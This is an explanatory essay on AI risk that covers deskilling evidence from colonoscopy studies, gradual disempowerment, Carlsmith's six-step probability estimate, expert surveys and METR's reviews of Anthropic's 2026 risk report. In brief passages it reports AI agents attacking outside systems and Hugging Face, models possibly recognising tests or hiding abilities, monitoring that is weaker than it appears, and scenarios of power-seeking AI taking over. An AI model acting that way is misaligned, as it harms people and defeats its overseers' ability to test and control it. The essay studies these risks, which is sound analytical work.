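People can take back a job from AI only if they still know how to do it. Grey and Segerie call growing dependence on AI for mental work that people used to do themselves "enfeeblement". The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes become cancerous. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), when the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of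 examinations before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. People sometimes misremember it as "6% fewer tumours", which understates the fall and suggests that the doctors were missing cancers. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

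A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. For the less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

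Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain the lost skill once they stop using AI.

Even a lasting loss might be worth accepting. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points. If a hospital gained 9 points when the AI was running and lost 6 when it was not, it would still find adenomas in a larger share of examinations overall, as long as the AI was running more than 40% of the time. This is the kind of locally sensible handover that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. The hospital's patients benefit, and the hospital becomes more dependent on the AI.

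### How much do people delegate?

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions that involved their values, such as what to say to someone, and appeared to use the scripts word for word. Others treated the AI as an authority over them. In the user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower the user became more common over time, but the researchers could not tell why. People who choose to give feedback may also differ from other users.

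At work, people hand over far more labour than control to AI. By August, OpenAI's agents were doing more work than the people in its research organisation, but people still decided what to work on.

All this falls far short of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever getting it back, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. Someone who sends a friend a message written by AI can still write the next one unaided, and can still vote. The Norwegian trial is mild evidence against the worry, because the doctors carried on about as well as before when the clinics took the AI away. However, switching off one tool in three clinics is much easier than removing AI from a whole economy.

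### Would ownership, law or protest protect people?

People own the companies that own the AI, so they could in principle live on the profits and keep giving the orders. Kulveit and his co-authors accept that this might keep people rich, but doubt it would keep them in charge. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano similarly imagined investors whose AI advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect.

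The example of the aristocracy supports only part of this conclusion, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, not to their machines. Ownership would also do little for the many people who own almost nothing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent imagines people handing key decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies, whose owners would gain influence over everyone else. Most people could then lose control even though a few kept it.

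Laws could require that a person, rather than an AI, make certain decisions. Such laws cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around them and countries without them to gain an economic advantage. That pressure is real, but it does not always make countries abandon expensive rules. Many rich countries have kept rules on child labour and workplace safety for generations while trading with countries that have weaker ones.

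A more familiar objection is that people have feared automation for two centuries, and it has mostly made them richer. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the more complicated work around them, but AI may be able to do that work too. They also present a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. If AI does nine-tenths of a job, the remaining tenth becomes the bottleneck, so employers pay well for people who can do it. Once AI can do that tenth too, employers no longer need people for the job. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that people are safe. But the reply depends on AI becoming good at nearly everything, and the last tenth could remain difficult for a long time, especially in physical work.

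Probably the best criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe a public that barely resists. In their accounts, each change reinforces the next, and little counteracts them. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

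Resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most power to set limits on AI before it can replace them.

### What would count against it?

The theory can seem to fit any evidence, because its supporters could take growing poverty as a sign that people are losing power and growing wealth as something that hides the loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the idea still needs a formal definition, and that people might not detect the decline until they had given up their authority. Kasirzadeh answers a similar complaint by arguing that the accumulative theory's complexity is an advantage because it encourages detailed monitoring.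 But monitoring helps only if researchers decide beforehand which results would prove them wrong.

Kulveit and his co-authors propose several measures, including the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how well democratic processes still affect what governments do. A stable share of income for workers would be weak evidence against the theory today, because AI cannot yet do most jobs. It would count heavily against the theory if AI could do nearly all jobs more cheaply than people and employers still needed people.

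The most direct test of the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is whether people lose political power when others stop needing their work. Suppose workers' share of income fell from 60% to 30% in several democracies. If, for decades afterwards, voters there could still remove governments, raise taxes on AI companies and take decisions back from AI about as easily as before, the claim would be wrong.

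## How likely is a catastrophe, and why do experts disagree?

Some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Their estimates range from well under 1% to near-certainty. Veiga reported in September 2026 that there is no consensus on how likely the catastrophic scenarios are, and no widely accepted estimate of when any of them might happen. The forecasts are also hard to check, because it could take decades to find out whether people are gradually losing control, and nobody would be alive after an extinction to compare the forecasts with what happened.

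### A calculation in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the worry about misaligned AI into six premises about the period up to 2070. It estimates the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
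| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

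Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for each premise.

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total. If the chance that safe versions are much harder to build were 80% instead of 40%, the total would be about 10%. If the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster growing into permanent disempowerment were 10% instead of 40%, the total would be 1.3%. Smaller changes in the same direction also add up quickly. Raising each of the first five estimates by ten points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1%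 and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true in December 2026 than they did in 2021. AI has solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve, and companies plainly want agents that can plan. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures raises his estimate of the risk to 9.9%. But the other figures should probably change too. Powerful systems that arrive in the 2020s leave safety researchers less time than Carlsmith allowed for. On the other hand, the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were the kind of early warning that he hoped would lead people to correct their mistakes.

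### Does multiplying hide the danger?

Multiplying the estimates is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. The dispute is about whether people can make such estimates without bias.

Most people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower final probability. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Suppose a cautious forecaster never gives anything a probability above 80%. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, this forecaster can't put the risk above about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power). If safety requires six things to go right, the same forecaster can't put the chance of safety above about 26%, so the risk is at least about 74%.

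*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also criticizes Carlsmith for asking how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this may push readers towards estimates that are too low. Nate Soares similarly objected that it may be more natural to think of many routes to disaster, any of which would be enough. For example, five independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 23%.

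When people estimate how likely a later premise is, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. By the time AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, developers and governments must have missed or ignored many warnings. Forecasters who picture today's institutions responding to a new problem will be too optimistic about what happens next.

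Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, but replies in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not dividing a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He considers this a weak check because he had grown used to thinking in six steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Shah used the same premises, so any bias built into them would affect his estimate too.

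Carlsmith also had broader doubts about his argument. It describes a very specific future, and most such detailed visions turn out wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. His calculation leaves out misuse, coups and any other catastrophe that does not involve AI systems seeking power for themselves.

### What surveys have found

Estimates gathered from many people depend less on any one person's social circle. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters, spent months predicting disasters and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among AI experts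 and about 2% among superforecasters.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. All had published at leading AI conferences or journals, but only about 15% of those invited took part. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the wording, or who received which question, affected the answers at least as much as any considered view of the risk.

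The newest large survey, of 272 experts, included the warning about owners of AI companies gaining influence over everyone else. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results. The experts considered 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030 and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

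They also considered a future with cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- power centralisation

All 24 stayed above 5%. The experts evidently expected precautions to help, but not nearly enough.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

The MIT result is a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, which can be much smaller than human extinction. A 10% chance of extinction by then would be far more alarming than the earlier surveys' results. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a loss that is hard to measure but affects a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

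A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 times higher. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so an AI disaster that cost much less than Katrina could count as catastrophic in the MIT survey even if nobody died.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
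| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| MIT survey | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
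| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | Within ten years | 10% |

Coxon is a researcher who announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly. His figure has almost nothing in common with the MIT figure except that both are 10%.

MIT also reports means, whereas the tournament and the 2023 survey figures are medians. If nine experts answer 2% and one answers 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is 10.8%. The 18 risks can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. For example, competition between companies can lead to dangerous capabilities, which can then lead to cyberattacks. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but if the same few events accounted for all 18, the total could be little more than 10%.

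Some researchers doubt that such percentages mean much. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. Doctors who test a new drug already know what liver damage looks like, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody can list all the harms that might occur, so a probability for "catastrophe" has to include events nobody has thought of.

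Their remedy comes from insurance. American insurers have had to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta, an attack that never happened. Carpenter and his co-authors want one team to write similarly detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate team of underwriters to estimate their likelihood and cost, with each round informing the next. The teams are separate because a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. The method should do better than counting past cases, which would put the risk of anything unprecedented at zero, but it would miss disasters that the writers failed to imagine.

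### Low risk in July 2026

Experts agree more about the models that already exist. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models up to July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this rating could be wrong if the models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, or if their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow.

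Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

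METR reviewed another section in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, its successor may not be safe. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's estimate, which covers decades in which AI is likely to become far more capable. But the finding is evidence against the view that the July models could already have taken over.

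### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts who have seen the same evidence can still disagree because they started from very different positions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for the causes of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

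Suppose both groups then learn of an incident that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If they update correctly, the worried group's estimate should rise from 20% to 71% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1.2%, so the two groups would still disagree widely.

People start from different comparisons. Some begin with humans and chimpanzees, where the more intelligent species controls the other's fate. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but do not control their fate, and chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people can shape the AI they build. Sceptics are more likely to begin with the long record of failed predictions of doom.

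Different views about timing also explain part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics seem more doubtful that such harm will happen soon than that it could happen at all.

People also disagree about what counts as evidence. In September 2026 ABC News asked several analysts whether AI could escape human control and kill millions. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology saw the attack on Hugging Face as a warning that a swarm of agents given vague instructions might attack hospitals next. Peter Slattery, who led the work on MIT's AI Risk Repository, found the takeover scenario somewhat credible but said it was very uncertain whether AI could keep improving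 itself. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk received media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

All three had the same incidents to consider. Someone who already expects agents to pursue goals at other people's expense will see the attack on Hugging Face as confirmation. A sceptic can reply that it happened in a hacking test and that nobody died. To change a sceptic's mind, an incident would probably have to happen in ordinary use, with the usual protections running. A worried person might reasonably change their mind if much more capable agents went for years without a similar incident.

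The third source of disagreement is trust in companies and governments. Carlsmith notes that people have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation, partly because of its record on climate change. Suppose two people agree on the technical questions and accept his first three estimates. One trusts institutions to respond to warnings, and puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 20% and the chance that it grows into permanent disempowerment at 20%. The other doesn't trust them, and puts these chances at 90% and 70%. Their overall risk estimates are 0.8% and 12%.

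Outsiders also have to decide how far to trust what companies disclose. Anthropic told METR that it removed evidence from the November assessment of its research speed to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is sensible, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's word.

### Are the warnings vague or self-serving?

Some analysts who spoke to ABC News complained that warnings of a society-wide attack by AI are usually vague hypotheticals. The criticism is fair to the one-sentence 2023 statement, which gave no mechanism, and to Coxon's 10% estimate, which has a deadline but no published chain of steps behind it. It is much less fair to Carlsmith, who wrote down each step so that critics could attack it, though he conceded that the premises were too imprecise for a betting market. Amodei's warning about a botnet is specific enough that it could be proved wrong within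 a year.

Other critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger because doing so makes their products sound powerful, or because strict rules would burden smaller competitors. These critics have plenty to point to at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts his appeals for a slower pace with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays complaints from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws.

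Amodei replied that Anthropic had also done things that cost it money, such as supporting California's SB 53, filtering biological research aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. He defended staying at the forefront as a way to raise standards across the industry, but accepted that the company had handled some matters badly. Mowshowitz agreed that these steps were costly but thought circumstances had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

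Commercial interest can also lead a company to downplay danger. Calvin complained, among other things, about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' attacks on outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retracted that claim. A company that only wanted its models to sound frightening would have had little reason to write that letter.

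Some of the warnings come from people with no AI to sell, such as Turing and Wiener. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

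The Chinese government wants firm control over technology at home, and it would benefit from international limits on American companies that are ahead of China's. The essay is therefore better evidence that the worry has spread beyond Silicon Valley than that it is correct. But American companies and the Chinese Communist Party have different interests, so a single commercial motive can't easily explain all the warnings.

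### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Critics in AI ethics have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

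This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because the participants read only a few headlines and answered immediately. The experiments also did not measure how legislators spend their time or foundations their money, which are limited in a way that worry may not be. For example, a foundation that gives $10 million to research on loss of control cannot also give that money to research on biased hiring software.

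Some institutions have narrowed their focus, as the *International AI Safety Report* did in 2026. To find out whether present harms lost support overall, researchers would need to compare budgets, laws and enforcement before and after warnings about extinction became prominent, and account for the possibility that those warnings brought new money to the whole field.
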